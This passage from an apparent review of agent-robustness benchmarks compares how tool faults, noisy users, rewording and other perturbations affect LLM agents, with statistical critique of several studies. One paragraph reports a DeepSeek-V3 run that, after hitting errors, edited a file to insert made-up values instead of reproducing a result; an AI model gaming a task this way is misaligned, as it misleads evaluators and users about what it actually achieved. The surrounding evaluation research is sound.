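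This problem affects robustness tests in two ways. The clean run is easier than ordinary service, so part of the measured loss may only reflect the return to normal conditions. Simulated users are also hard to control, and Wang and colleagues suggest this may be why user noise did less damage than tool noise in their tests.

A perturbation that lengthens the conversation also gives the simulated customer more chances to make mistakes. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the τ-bench approach to Southeast Asian languages, therefore counts the customer's errors separately from the agent's, per 100 turns. Its error categories include invented details, contradictions and ending the conversation too early. A robustness test could count errors the same way in clean and perturbed runs, although SEATauBench relies on another language model to label them.

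Model judges can give scores that are too high. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had also rated, its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale. If a judge adds the same amount to the scores of clean and perturbed runs, the absolute loss stays the same but the relative loss shrinks. For example, if clean and perturbed runs should score 60 and 45 but the judge gives them 70 and 55, the relative loss drops from 25% to 21%.

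The judge's instructions also matter. GPT-5.1 graded the runs in BioAgent Bench and gave more weight to completing the steps than to getting accurate numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps, and GPT-5.2 more than 90%. But when Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on all but one job, the lists of genes, pathways or other items in its results overlapped by 43% on average, or 48% without the job they didn't repeat, which they seem to have counted as zero. A perturbation could therefore make the results much less accurate and barely change the completion rate.

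Graders that check only the final result can miss shortcuts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a run in which DeepSeek-V3 was supposed to reproduce a result by running a script, but it hit errors and edited the file to include made-up values. If such a value happened to match the answer key, a fault test would count the run as a recovery.

### Model or system?

An apparent weakness in a model can be due largely to its scaffold. Fa and colleagues therefore treat every BioAgent Bench score as a measure of the model and scaffold together. In ToolMaze, adding a warning to the prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's relative loss under explicit transient failures from 36% to 2%.

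Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that researchers often use one label for different measurements. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If they used the same scaffold, the scores compare the models under that scaffold. If each had a scaffold optimised for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the higher score may be due to a better scaffold. A robustness test checks whether either conclusion still holds when other conditions change.

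Researchers must decide what they are testing and which conditions they will hold fixed or vary. Rewriting a system prompt changes the test conditions if they are testing a model, but it creates a different agent if they are testing a complete agent whose developer wrote that prompt. Similarly, a scaffold that automatically repeats failed calls makes a complete system more robust, but it also hides whether the model would have handled the failure itself.

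Many smaller parts of a scaffold can affect the comparison. The scaffold may reject a badly formatted tool call, repair it or prompt the model to try again. It may also summarise or delete the early messages when the conversation gets too long. The software that runs an open model can change its output too. In a long task, one different word can lead to a different tool call and a different result.

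One objection to a standard scaffold is that it would discourage people from designing better ones. Zhu and colleagues answer that leaderboards should rank models and complete systems separately, and report the range of scores across the tested conditions. This seems right, though they acknowledge that no standard scaffold is neutral. Xu and colleagues ran all ten models in Codex CLI, which OpenAI makes, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol may have had an advantage. Fa and colleagues' results ease this concern somewhat, since their best scores came from Codex CLI, including the 100% for Claude Opus 4.5, a competitor's model.

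### What 25 tasks can show

Xu and colleagues use 25 Toolathlon tasks, so each task is worth four points. The average clean score of 25.0 corresponds to about six successes per model, and Claude Opus 5's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash in clean runs, 32.0 to 28.0, is one task. GPT-5.6-Sol's score of 34.0 is impossible with one pass/fail run per task, but it would fit 17 successes in 50 runs, so that model may have had two clean runs per task.

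Testing a single perturbation on 25 tasks can reveal only very large effects. As with ReliabilityBench, at least six tasks would have to get worse to pass a sign test. Six of 25 tasks is a loss of 24 percentage points, almost the entire average clean score.

Each model's 300 perturbed runs on a benchmark look like a much larger sample. But they are 12 runs of each of the same 25 tasks, and a task that breaks under one perturbation is more likely to break under another. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two perturbed runs of the same task, then:

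Effective number of runs = 300 / (1 + 11ρ)

At ρ = 0, the 300 runs are all independent, and a score of 18.4% has a standard error of 2.2 points. At ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 46 independent runs, and the standard error rises to 5.7 points. At ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 25, and the standard error is 7.7 points.

Comparing each perturbed run with a clean run of the same task partly controls for task difficulty. However, all 12 comparisons for a task use the same clean run, so any luck in that run affects all of them.

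Splitting the results into subgroups makes the samples even smaller. Xu and colleagues report that rewriting a tool's description did roughly four times as much damage to Hunyuan-3-High as adding or removing a tool, but this comparison is based on a net loss of four successes in 19 runs, compared with one in 23 and one in 19. Their 30 audited failures also come from only 13 tasks, so the same cause may appear several times.

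BioAgent Bench has the same problem to a greater degree, since it runs each job only once per perturbation. Fa and colleagues report that padding the prompt reduced completion by 28 points on average. Completion fell by 100 points on each of three jobs and rose by 75 on another. Without the three that fell by 100, completion would have risen by about 3 points on average. Fa and colleagues describe these results as suggestive.

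Researchers can get more accurate error estimates by resampling whole tasks instead of individual runs. They draw 25 tasks at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and keep all the clean and perturbed runs of each task together. They calculate the loss, repeat the process thousands of times, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. *Task Success Is Not Enough* resamples templates instead, because its 201 tasks come from 47 templates and tasks built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

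Resampling measures the uncertainty but can't reduce it. Suppose a perturbation turns 20% of tasks from success to failure and another 10% from failure to success, for a net loss of 10 percentage points. With one clean and one perturbed run per task, researchers would need about 230 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss.

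## Which disturbances harm agents most

The three broadest robustness tests rank disturbances differently. In Princeton's tests, most models handle tool faults and changed interfaces almost perfectly, and their performance drops most when someone rewords the request. In AgentNoiseBench, bad tool results do more damage than confusing input from users. In AgentPerturb, the most harmful disturbance is a faulty written procedure on APEX-Agents tasks and a missing detail in the user's request on Toolathlon tasks.

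### The rankings in numbers

The 15 models on Princeton's tracker have average robustness scores of 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for changed formats and 0.86 for rewording, which are relative losses of about 3%, 5% and 14%. Rewording has the lowest score for 13 of the models. In the tracker's averages, all three scores vary about equally between models (standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06), because a few models do badly on faults or formats. Rabanser and colleagues, however, describe rewording as the test that separates models. The losses from rewording are concentrated on GAIA, and on τ-bench it hardly affects most of the leading models.

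Wang and colleagues tested 25 model configurations on τ²-Bench, where the average score fell from 64% to 42% with tool noise and to 56% with user noise. Tool noise did more harm than user noise to every configuration. On VitaBench, the two did almost equal harm on average. The average score fell from 41% to 32% with tool noise and to 33% with user noise, and tool noise was worse for only 14 of the 25 configurations.

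They also compared finer categories. They name contradictory instructions as the most harmful user noise and execution failures as the most harmful tool noise, and say that ambiguity does limited damage. Their detailed scores support only part of this. Averaged over the 16 or 17 configurations listed for each set of tasks, the losses in points are:

| Noise | Retail | In-store |
| --- | --- | --- |
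| Tool: execution failure | 40 | 16 |
| Tool: incomplete | 33 | 26 |
| Tool: erroneous | 24 | 3 |
| Tool: misleading | 20 | 10 |
| Tool: redundant | 7 | 0 |
| User: ambiguous | 18 | 16 |
| User: inconsistent | 14 | 18 |
| User: topic drift | 10 | 6 |
| User: redundant | 8 | 10 |
| User: boundary probing | 6 | 4 |

Ambiguity harmed every configuration more than contradiction did on the retail tasks. On the in-store tasks, it did slightly less harm than contradiction on average. Execution failures were the most harmful tool noise in retail, but incomplete data was worse in-store. The table omits the airline and delivery tasks because some of their columns look like copies of others. In the airline tasks, for example, the scores with misleading tool data match the scores with ambiguous requests for 15 of 16 configurations, and the sixteenth differs by 0.1. The in-store zero for redundant tool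 data is also doubtful because all 16 scores equal the clean ones.

Xu and colleagues could compare channels for only five of their ten models. On APEX-Agents, procedures were the most damaging channel to disturb and redundant information was the most damaging kind of change, but several combinations of channel and change did similar amounts of harm. On Toolathlon, deleting information from the user's request did far more harm than any of the other 11 combinations.

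In tests on one model, Hunyuan-3-High, replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered success by 21.1 points. Removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a fake one lowered it by 4.3. Removing an option from a tool's list of allowed values lowered it by 16.7 points, but that drop is a difference of one success in six cases.

### The user-side results nearly agree

Rewording caused a 14% loss in Princeton's tests, similar to the losses from user noise in AgentNoiseBench, which were 11% on τ²-Bench and 19% on VitaBench. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Tool disturbances caused losses of only 3% to 5% in Princeton's tests, compared with 34% and 23% in AgentNoiseBench. The main discrepancy to explain is therefore why Princeton's tool disturbances had so little effect.

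### Whether a retry clears the fault

If each tool call independently has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that three attempts in a row all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. In a task that needs ten calls, an agent that never retries would hit at least one failure in 89% of runs, while one that tries each call up to three times would be blocked in only about 8%.

Now suppose that a fifth of lookups return a false value, and that every retry returns the same one. Then 89% of runs still contain at least one false value. Retrying can even make things worse, because an agent may take the matching answers as confirmation.

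A false value that appears only once is an intermediate case. A second lookup would correct it, but the agent needs a reason to look again. Zhou and colleagues test an easier case in AgentRobustBench. The first tool call returns an error that looks temporary, and an agent that retries with the correct tool gets full credit.

Princeton's fault test is even easier if it ran as in the published pseudocode, where software clears most faults and only about 2% of calls return one to the agent. In the text of the appendix, Rabanser and colleagues instead describe the agent retrying. Neither version includes a well-formed record with a false value among its faults.

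At such a low fault rate, an agent making ten calls would have a 19% chance of meeting at least one fault, so an agent that failed every run with a fault would still score about 0.81. A score of 0.97 would mean that agents failed roughly one in six of the runs in which they met a fault and would otherwise have succeeded. That is decent, but it isn't close to a ceiling. With 20 calls per run, the estimate would fall to about one in ten.

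### Whether the agent can see it

In ToolMaze, implicit failures do much more damage than explicit ones, so visibility seems to explain much of the harm. AgentNoiseBench reports the opposite pattern in retail, where execution failures, which are visible to the agent, lowered scores by 40 points and false data lowered them by 24.

Whether the failures persist could reconcile the two. Wang and colleagues say execution failures do damage because they cut the agent off from its environment. This suggests that calling again didn't help, although they don't state whether it could. If the shop's order lookup is down for good and nothing replaces it, the agent can't issue Mei's refund even though it can see the problem. Such a task may be impossible, in which case the 40 points partly reflect tasks that no agent could complete.

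The harm also depends on whether later actions use the false value. Kraishan corrupted one result per run by changing a number by 20–60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Agents often missed the corruption, yet a corrupted run and a clean run reached the same end state about as often as two clean runs did. The real data stayed intact and later calls returned it correctly, so a false value that no later action used did not change the end state. It could still have misled the user, which comparing end states doesn't capture. In ToolMaze, later calls need the output of earlier ones, so a false value is much more likely to spread.

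An error message can also discourage a retry that would have worked. Each of Kraishan's faults occurs once, and later calls behave normally. Yet agents recovered clearly less often after a message that a tool was unavailable, but not after a message rejecting an argument name. Both faults targeted tools the task needed and typically occurred at the fifth step. The agents probably took "unavailable" to be permanent and stopped calling the tool.

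Xu and colleagues attribute their 21-point loss from false tool descriptions to how hard the errors are to notice. In one case, the description of a file-reading tool wrongly claimed that it could open only certain types of file. The tool still worked and raised no error, so the agent had no sign that the description was wrong. A missing or fake tool is easier to notice. It may also be easier to work around, since these agents ran in Codex CLI and at least some of them could use shell commands to do a missing tool's job. The difference between these disturbances is itself uncertain, because it comes from so few runs.

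### How strong and how frequent it is

Wang and colleagues searched for the noise that most harms a reference agent. Rabanser and colleagues used a fixed list of format changes at medium intensity, without trying to maximise the damage. Given this difference in design, we would expect a gap between their results even if the agents were equally robust.

Tests also use the same label for disturbances of very different strength. In AgentNoiseBench, a redundant request means the customer asks the same question twice. In AgentPerturb, it can mean at least 300 words of irrelevant backstory before the request, and a redundant procedure can include 300 words of unrelated tutorials. This difference probably helps explain why redundancy was among the milder disturbances in AgentNoiseBench but the most damaging type on APEX-Agents in AgentPerturb.

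"Changed interface" also covers different kinds of tests. Rabanser and colleagues rename reservation_id to reservationId to test whether an agent depends on familiar names. They show the agent the new name and translate it back before the call runs, so an agent that reads the tool's description will succeed. AgentPerturb tests what an agent does when its documentation is wrong. The description may list a tool called search-code when the server accepts only search_code, so an agent that follows the description exactly gets an error.

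ToolRobustBench partly controls for the strength of disturbances, because Zheng and colleagues apply every kind at three levels to the same tasks and models. Changed tool names do the least harm, changed requests do more, and altered tool results do the most. This ranking supports Princeton's finding that new names are mostly harmless and AgentNoiseBench's finding that bad tool results are worse than bad requests. But the researchers judged what counts as "medium" for each kind of disturbance, so a medium change to a request and a medium change to a tool result may not be equally severe.

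### Whether the rewording keeps all the information

Princeton's prompt instructs GPT-4o to preserve all the original information when rewording a question, and the only filter in the appendix removes rewordings shorter than ten characters. The published examples show that the meaning can still shift. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A rewording names France and Paris outright, so the agent has fewer steps to work out. Other rewordings could drop information. On GAIA, where the grader requires a near-exact match, losing a short instruction about the answer's format could turn a correct answer into a failure. Nobody has reported how often rewording changed a question's meaning, so some of the 14% may come from damaged questions.

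AgentPerturb's missing-information test deliberately makes requests incomplete. Its editing rules allow removing an essential fact, the required answer format or the folder to work in, so it mainly tests whether agents ask questions. Its large effect on Toolathlon is consistent with the mild effect of rewording on τ-bench, where the agent has all the information it needs.

The uncooperative customers simulated by Shim et al. left nothing out of their requests, but agents still did worse when the customers asked for unavailable services, wandered off the subject, became impatient or spoke in fragments. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the damage varies between tasks because a slightly misread request in τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid actions, while on GAIA it can start a different web search, and each later step builds on the wrong results.

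### Which models and tasks

The channel ranking for APEX-Agents depends heavily on two of the five models compared. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41 points and Qwen3.8-Max lost 28, which together make up 83% of the five models' combined loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 lost under 4 points each, so they had little effect on which channel ranked worst. On Toolathlon, losses ranged only from 5 to 9 points, so the result reflects the five models more evenly.

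Xu and colleagues also checked whether tasks that break under one disturbance tend to break under another. The average correlation was 0.45 between disturbances of the same channel, 0.37 between disturbances of the same type, and 0.39 between disturbances that shared neither. They conclude that the channel matters more than the type, but the differences are small, and the interval for the gap between channel and type runs from 0.00 to 0.15. Much of what makes a task fragile seems to be common to all the disturbances.

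The task can change the ranking of disturbances even when the models and the noise generator stay the same. In AgentNoiseBench, false data lowered scores by 24 points on retail tasks and 3 points on in-store tasks. The researchers don't explain the difference, but it is another reason to doubt that any single ranking applies to agents in general.

### The tests side by side

Results in percentages are relative losses. "Hidden" means that nothing in the altered material marks it as wrong.

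| Test | Channel | Visibility | Persistence | Strength | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Princeton, faults | Tool results | Nearly all explicit | Software retries up to three times | About 2% of calls reach the agent with a fault | 3% |
| Princeton, formats | Tool names and data | Visible | Whole run, but consistent | Medium | 5% |
| Princeton, rewording | Request | Visible, facts meant to be kept | Whole run | Typos and fragments | 14% |
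| AgentNoiseBench, tool noise | Tool results | Mixed | Not stated | Tuned for harm | 34% on τ²-Bench, 23% on VitaBench |
| AgentNoiseBench, user noise | Request | Mixed | Not stated | Tuned for harm | 11% on τ²-Bench, 19% on VitaBench |
| AgentPerturb, missing request details | Request | Hidden unless the agent spots the gap | Until the agent asks | Needed facts removed | Worst on Toolathlon |
| AgentPerturb, procedures | Written plan | Mixed | Whole run | From a misspelling to 300 extra words | Worst on APEX-Agents |
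| AgentPerturb, false description | Tool description | Hidden | Whole run | One false description | 21 points, one model |
| AgentPerturb, tool removed or added | Set of tools | Visible | Whole run | One or more tools | 5 and 4 points, one model |
| Kraishan, false value | Tool results | Hidden | One call | One altered value | No clear loss |

### What remains of the conflict

The Princeton and AgentNoiseBench results on tool faults are mostly compatible because the two tests expose agents to different faults. In the Princeton test, software clears most of the injected faults, so the agent sees only a few brief, obvious errors. AgentNoiseBench applies noise chosen for its harm, including false and incomplete records. An agent could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but struggle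 with rewording, but this is less puzzling given how few of the failures reach the agent. They also acknowledge that their disturbances cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

AgentPerturb doesn't show which of the other two tests is right, because it doesn't change the data in tool results. Its tool disturbances change what the agent reads about a tool, while AgentNoiseBench's change what the tool returns. Neither of the other tests disturbs procedures in a comparable way, so they can't confirm or refute AgentPerturb's result for APEX-Agents.

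AgentNoiseBench and ToolMaze still differ on whether a visible failure or a plausible falsehood does more harm. Persistence is a likely explanation, but no one has reported whether AgentNoiseBench's failures cleared on a second call. It is also unclear why complete rewordings do so much harm on GAIA, because the scores would be the same whether the rewording accidentally removed information or the agents were sensitive to style.

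### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would disturb the same fact through every channel. In Mei's refund, researchers could alter the price of the cheapest replacement chair in her request, the shop's policy, a summary of an earlier chat, a tool's description or a tool's result. A visible disturbance would mark the price as unavailable, while a hidden one would replace it with a wrong but plausible price. If the disturbance were brief, the agent could get the true price by checking the same source again. If it were lasting, the agent would need a different source.

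That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 conditions, plus a clean run. Detecting a 10-point loss took roughly 230 tasks in the earlier example, so each model would need about 4,830 runs. τ²-bench has 279 tasks, but some have faulty answer keys and many would need a second source for the disturbed fact. A script should confirm that the true value is reachable in every condition, and the scaffold should not retry calls on its own. Researchers could then repeat part of the test with automatic retries to measure how much protection the retries add.

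If the channels did about equal harm under matched conditions, the existing rankings would mostly reflect how long the disturbances lasted and how well they were hidden. If a wrong price in Mei's request still did more harm than the same wrong price in a tool result, agents would really be more vulnerable to errors from users. A separate comparison on GAIA could test the effect of rewording. People would check each reworded task against the original and remove any that had lost or gained information, so any remaining drop in performance would come from the style alone.

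## Whether more capable models are more robust

On one view, robustness comes with general capability, so developers can get more robust agents just by building better models. A model that understands careless requests, notices absurd prices and thinks of workarounds should cope better when something goes wrong. On the other view, robustness needs its own training and tests, because a model can get better at clean tasks without learning what to do when a tool breaks. Meituan's results fit the second view, since clean training raised the relative loss on both its benchmarks, but those results come from one model.

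Researchers who address this question measure three things: the score under noise, the share of the clean score lost to noise, and how steady the results are across runs. These measures can rank agents differently. For example, Agent-Reflex completed more tasks under noise than NoisyAgent but lost a larger share of its clean score. Of the three, the share lost is the best evidence on whether robustness is separate from capability.

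### Two years of releases

Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over 24 months and found only small improvements in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. They suggest that τ-bench's structured tools make consistent behaviour easier than GAIA's open web tasks do.

How far reliability lags accuracy depends partly on how the gains are measured. Between the least and most accurate agents on the group's current tracker, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. Those are gains of 63 and 16 points out of 100, but reliability started only 31 points short of a perfect score. Accuracy closes 76% of its gap to a perfect score and reliability closes 52%, so reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw gains suggest.

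Overall reliability averages robustness with consistency and predictability, so robustness can improve while the total stays nearly flat. Rabanser and colleagues list robustness on GAIA as one of the exceptions to the nearly flat trend, and find that robustness generally improves with model size. Most models already score near 1 for tool faults and changed formats, so the improvement probably comes mainly from handling rewording better, where the newest models show modest gains.

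Their best evidence for the second view is that calibration and safety improved noticeably, while consistency and the ability to tell successes from failures improved little. If reliability followed from capability alone, all four should have improved more or less together. The group suspects that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, though the companies don't publish enough to confirm it.

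They also compared GAIA's three levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell on harder tasks, but robustness to faults and changed formats stayed about the same. They infer that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on how well it reasons about a task. However, most scores were close to the maximum, so this comparison had little chance of finding a relationship.

### Ten models, two benchmarks

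Xu and colleagues tested whether more capable models have smaller relative losses, measuring capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general score published by the firm Artificial Analysis. More capable models tended to lose less on both benchmarks, but the association was weak and not statistically significant on either. Rank correlations recalculated from their tables are about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

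With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test this small would miss it roughly two times in three. The result is therefore consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. On APEX-Agents, the three most capable models lost an average of 8%, compared with 27% for the other seven. On Toolathlon, the average losses were 17% and 35%.

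Models with similar capability scores can differ widely in robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 53 on the index and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 52. On APEX-Agents, Pro lost 4.4% of its clean score and Flash lost 46.6%, although Flash had the higher clean score. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even with 25 tasks. But this is the most striking pair among ten models, and the gap nearly disappears on Toolathlon, where Pro lost 24.7% and Flash lost 23.6%.

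The index is a rough measure of the agents that Xu and colleagues ran. They used the highest published score in each model family because their records don't show every model's reasoning setting. Kimi-K3, for example, scores 60 on the index but had the lowest clean score on APEX-Agents.

Capability can also be measured by the clean score on the same benchmark. Xu and colleagues write that clean scores are weak predictors of the loss, and on APEX-Agents the rank correlation between the clean score and the share of it that a model keeps is about −0.13. On Toolathlon, however, the correlation is about 0.77, so models with higher clean scores lost clearly smaller shares. Luck in the clean runs can't easily explain this, because a lucky clean score makes the loss look larger. The pattern disappears when the loss is measured in points, since every model lost between 4 and 9.

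A model's robustness on one benchmark also barely predicts its robustness on the other. The correlation between the two rankings of relative loss is about 0.05. Noisy measurement must explain some of this low correlation, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each model has one general level of robustness, whether or not capability determines it.

### Larger models

In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues estimate that basic task success improves 3.66 times as fast with model size as fault tolerance does. The estimate is the ratio of the slopes of two straight lines, fitted to results from six open-weight models against the logarithm of their total parameters. For each tenfold increase in parameters, clean success rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate, averaged over all four types of failure, by 4.88 points.

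These are the six models' percentages with the standard prompt:

| Model | Clean success | Recovery: explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 | 77.8 | 21.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 75.1 | 22.9 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 78.0 | 28.4 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 11.4 | 9.2 |
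| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 67.2 | 35.3 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 84.7 | 37.7 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

No model recovered from more than 13% of implicit failures, so two of the four numbers in each average are near zero and can hardly differ between models. If all the improvement came from explicit failures, recovery from those would have to rise by 9.76 points per tenfold increase to produce the average of 4.88. Clean success would then improve only 1.8 times faster than explicit recovery. The low scores on implicit failures may also reflect a real weakness, since Gemini caught many of these failures after a warning, but they are too low to show whether models are improving slowly or not at all.

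Weak agents also often fail before they reach the fault, and the recovery rate excludes those runs. Their recovery rates are therefore probably based on easier tasks and too high, which would flatten the slope.

The larger of the two Qwen3.5 models has about 11 times as many parameters as the smaller, but its clean success is only half a point higher and its average recovery rate only 0.1 points higher. Most of the slope for clean success therefore comes from differences between companies, which also differ in data and training methods. The figure of 3.66 is too precise for a sample of six models with no published margin of error. The data do support the more modest claim that the models with much better clean success weren't much better at recovering.

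Zhou and colleagues can better separate the effect of a model's size from that of its developer in AgentRobustBench, because they compare several sizes within each of three model families. They emphasise two kinds of perturbation. One adds misleading information about a tool's cost or speed, and the other makes the agent's first tool call fail. The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from their clean scores and the drops they report.

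| Model | Clean | All perturbations | Misleading information | First call fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 44.8 | 26.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 52.9 | 28.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 47.6 | 28.5 | 41.8 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 50.8 | 27.0 | 38.3 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 47.9 | 27.7 | 44.9 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 42.6 |
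| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 52.7 | 28.6 | 46.5 |

In each family, the 32B model scored 3 to 8 points higher than the 8B model across all perturbations combined. The share of the score lost to perturbations changed less. From 8B to 32B, it fell from 33% to 30% for Qwen3 and from 29% to 23% for MUA-RL, but rose from 33% to 35% for LoopTool. When the first call failed, LoopTool-32B also had a slightly lower absolute score than LoopTool-8B.

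Zhou and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't reliably close the gap, which is fair for this range of sizes. They name MUA-RL as the one family whose largest model has the smallest losses, but in their table the 14B version has smaller losses than the largest from both misleading information and failed calls. The margins of error on these losses are about 7 points, so many of the differences between models in the same family could be due to chance. Results from open models spanning a fourfold range of sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, are also weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

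### Thinking on and off

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before acting. Comparing a model with this mode on and off is a cleaner test than comparing unrelated models, because the developer and usually most of the training stay the same.

Wang and colleagues claim that reasoning ability and robustness aren't closely related, and that thinking models were less robust in most of their scenarios. That comparison is between two different groups of models. Their main table also lists eight models both with and without thinking. The next table gives the relative loss under tool noise calculated from those results, in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

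| Model | τ²-Bench | VitaBench | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 → 22 | 17 → 20 | 15 → 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 → 33 | 23 → 16 | 21 → 21 |
| GLM-4.6 | 35 → 25 | 20 → 18 | 17 → 23 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 → 30 | 29 → 26 | 18 → 18 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 → 36 | 36 → 28 | 23 → 33 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 39 → 37 | 24 → 10 | 23 → 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 → 38 | 31 → 31 | 19 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 → 47 | 38 → 52 | 29 → 19 |
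| Average | 37 → 33 | 27 → 25 | 21 → 21 |

On τ²-Bench, six of the eight models lost a smaller share of their score with thinking on. The published scores have only two decimals, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but the improvements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6 are large. On search questions, Qwen3-Max and GLM-4.6 lost clearly more with thinking on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost slightly more. With user noise, four models lost less with thinking on and four lost more, on each of the two benchmarks that include it.

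The effect of thinking varies with the model and the task, so the claim that reasoning and robustness aren't closely related still holds. The stronger claim, that thinking models are less robust, is wrong for tool noise on τ²-Bench. Even when all the thinking models are compared with all the others, their average loss there is smaller, at 31% against 38%. On search questions, the thinking models do lose more, at 22% against 18%.

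Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to reasoning models treating noise as a meaningful signal and building elaborate arguments around it. This explanation fits the search questions better than τ²-Bench, where none of the eight models scored lower under tool noise with thinking on. The difference is perhaps because the search agent has to assemble its answer from whatever the search returns. A larger relative loss didn't always mean a lower score under noise. With thinking on, Qwen3-Max's noisy search score rose from 24% to 33%, because its clean score rose even more.

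### Steadier results

Greater capability seems to help least with consistency across runs. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

Their formula for outcome consistency could produce some of this pattern by itself, since it gives constant failure the same score as constant success. Suppose a small model always solves 15% of tasks and never solves the rest. A larger one always solves 50%, solves another 30% half the time, and never solves the remaining 20%. The small model's outcome consistency is 1 and the larger one's is 0.7, but the larger model succeeds in all five runs on about 51% of tasks, compared with 15% for the small one. An operator would call the larger model more dependable, except for predicting which tasks will fail.

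Similarly, some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, which the group attributes to the models failing them every time. But for most models, costs became less predictable on these tasks. Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on them, which leaves more room for costs to vary.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others in the Princeton tests, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. They weren't significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA. Most of the comparisons are between different models, so newer training may account for some of the advantage. The consistency runs contained no perturbations, so they don't test whether stronger models are more consistent when tools fail.

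## Whether trained robustness carries over to new failures

More capable models aren't reliably more robust, so developers have a reason to train for robustness directly. Chen and colleagues think that training with noise teaches an agent to recover from errors and adapt to surprises in general. But the agent may learn to handle only the faults it was trained on. If the benchmark contains those same faults, a higher score is consistent with both explanations.

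*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) also criticises existing methods for usually targeting one specified type of perturbation, which leaves robustness to a broader range an open problem. Trained defences against attacks can be narrow too. Meta SecAlign resisted AgentDojo's static attacks, but on another benchmark it usually failed against an attack that adapted to it.

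Training an agent on the kinds of faults in a benchmark can make it more useful. AgentNoiseBench's categories come from logs of real conversations, so an agent trained on them should work better for a shop with similar customers. But its score then measures only how it handles those kinds of noise, and the shop also needs to know how it handles other failures.

### How independent was NoisyAgent's test?

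The main text of the NoisyAgent paper lists seven kinds of training noise, and all seven closely match types among the ten in AgentNoiseBench. Some definitions are almost the same word for word. For example, Chen and colleagues define misleading tool output as "incorrect or inconsistent information", which is nearly how Wang and colleagues define erroneous output. Only two AgentNoiseBench types, topic drift and boundary probing, have no clear counterpart in the NoisyAgent list, and the NoisyAgent appendix adds an "out-of-scope" category that may cover some of both. Eight of the 12 people who wrote the NoisyAgent paper also worked on AgentNoiseBench.

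The wording of the noise may still have been new to the agent. In training, a Qwen model wrote the noise, while AgentNoiseBench uses a prompt that Wang and colleagues tuned to harm a reference agent. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they also used that prompt in training.

It is also unclear whether the test tasks were new to the agent. The appendix lists τ²-Bench and VitaBench tasks as training data, which contradicts the main text, and it mentions no held-out set. The scores are consistent with testing on the full task sets. For example, 47.59% on clean retail tasks matches 217 successes in 456 runs, or four runs of each of τ²-Bench's 114 retail tasks. If the appendix is right, the test included tasks the agent had trained on.

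Chen and colleagues report the average success rate and pass@4, but neither measures how often an agent solves a task in all four runs (pass^4). On noisy retail tasks, the 8B model trained with NoisyAgent had 166 successes spread over 70 tasks, so its pass^4 could be anywhere from 0%, if it solved no task in all four runs, to 28%, if it solved 32 tasks every time and 38 once. For GSPO, the comparison method trained without noise, the range is 0% to 24%. Because these ranges overlap, the reported scores can't establish whether training with noise made the agent more consistent.

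The clean scores support the trainers' side. NoisyAgent led GSPO by 4.2 points under noise and by an average of 1.5 points on clean tasks, where practice with the test's noise can't help directly. Some of what it learned therefore seems to be useful more widely. However, the gain on clean tasks is small, and it shows transfer to clean tasks, not to new kinds of failure. Dong and colleagues' reproduction of NoisyAgent scored below the untrained model on BFCL V4, which is outside both test sets.

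An easy first check would be to break down the gains by type of noise. If they were as large for topic drift and boundary probing as for the kinds of noise used in training, the case that trained robustness doesn't carry over to new failures would be weaker.

### Bench2Robust: retry, switch or stop

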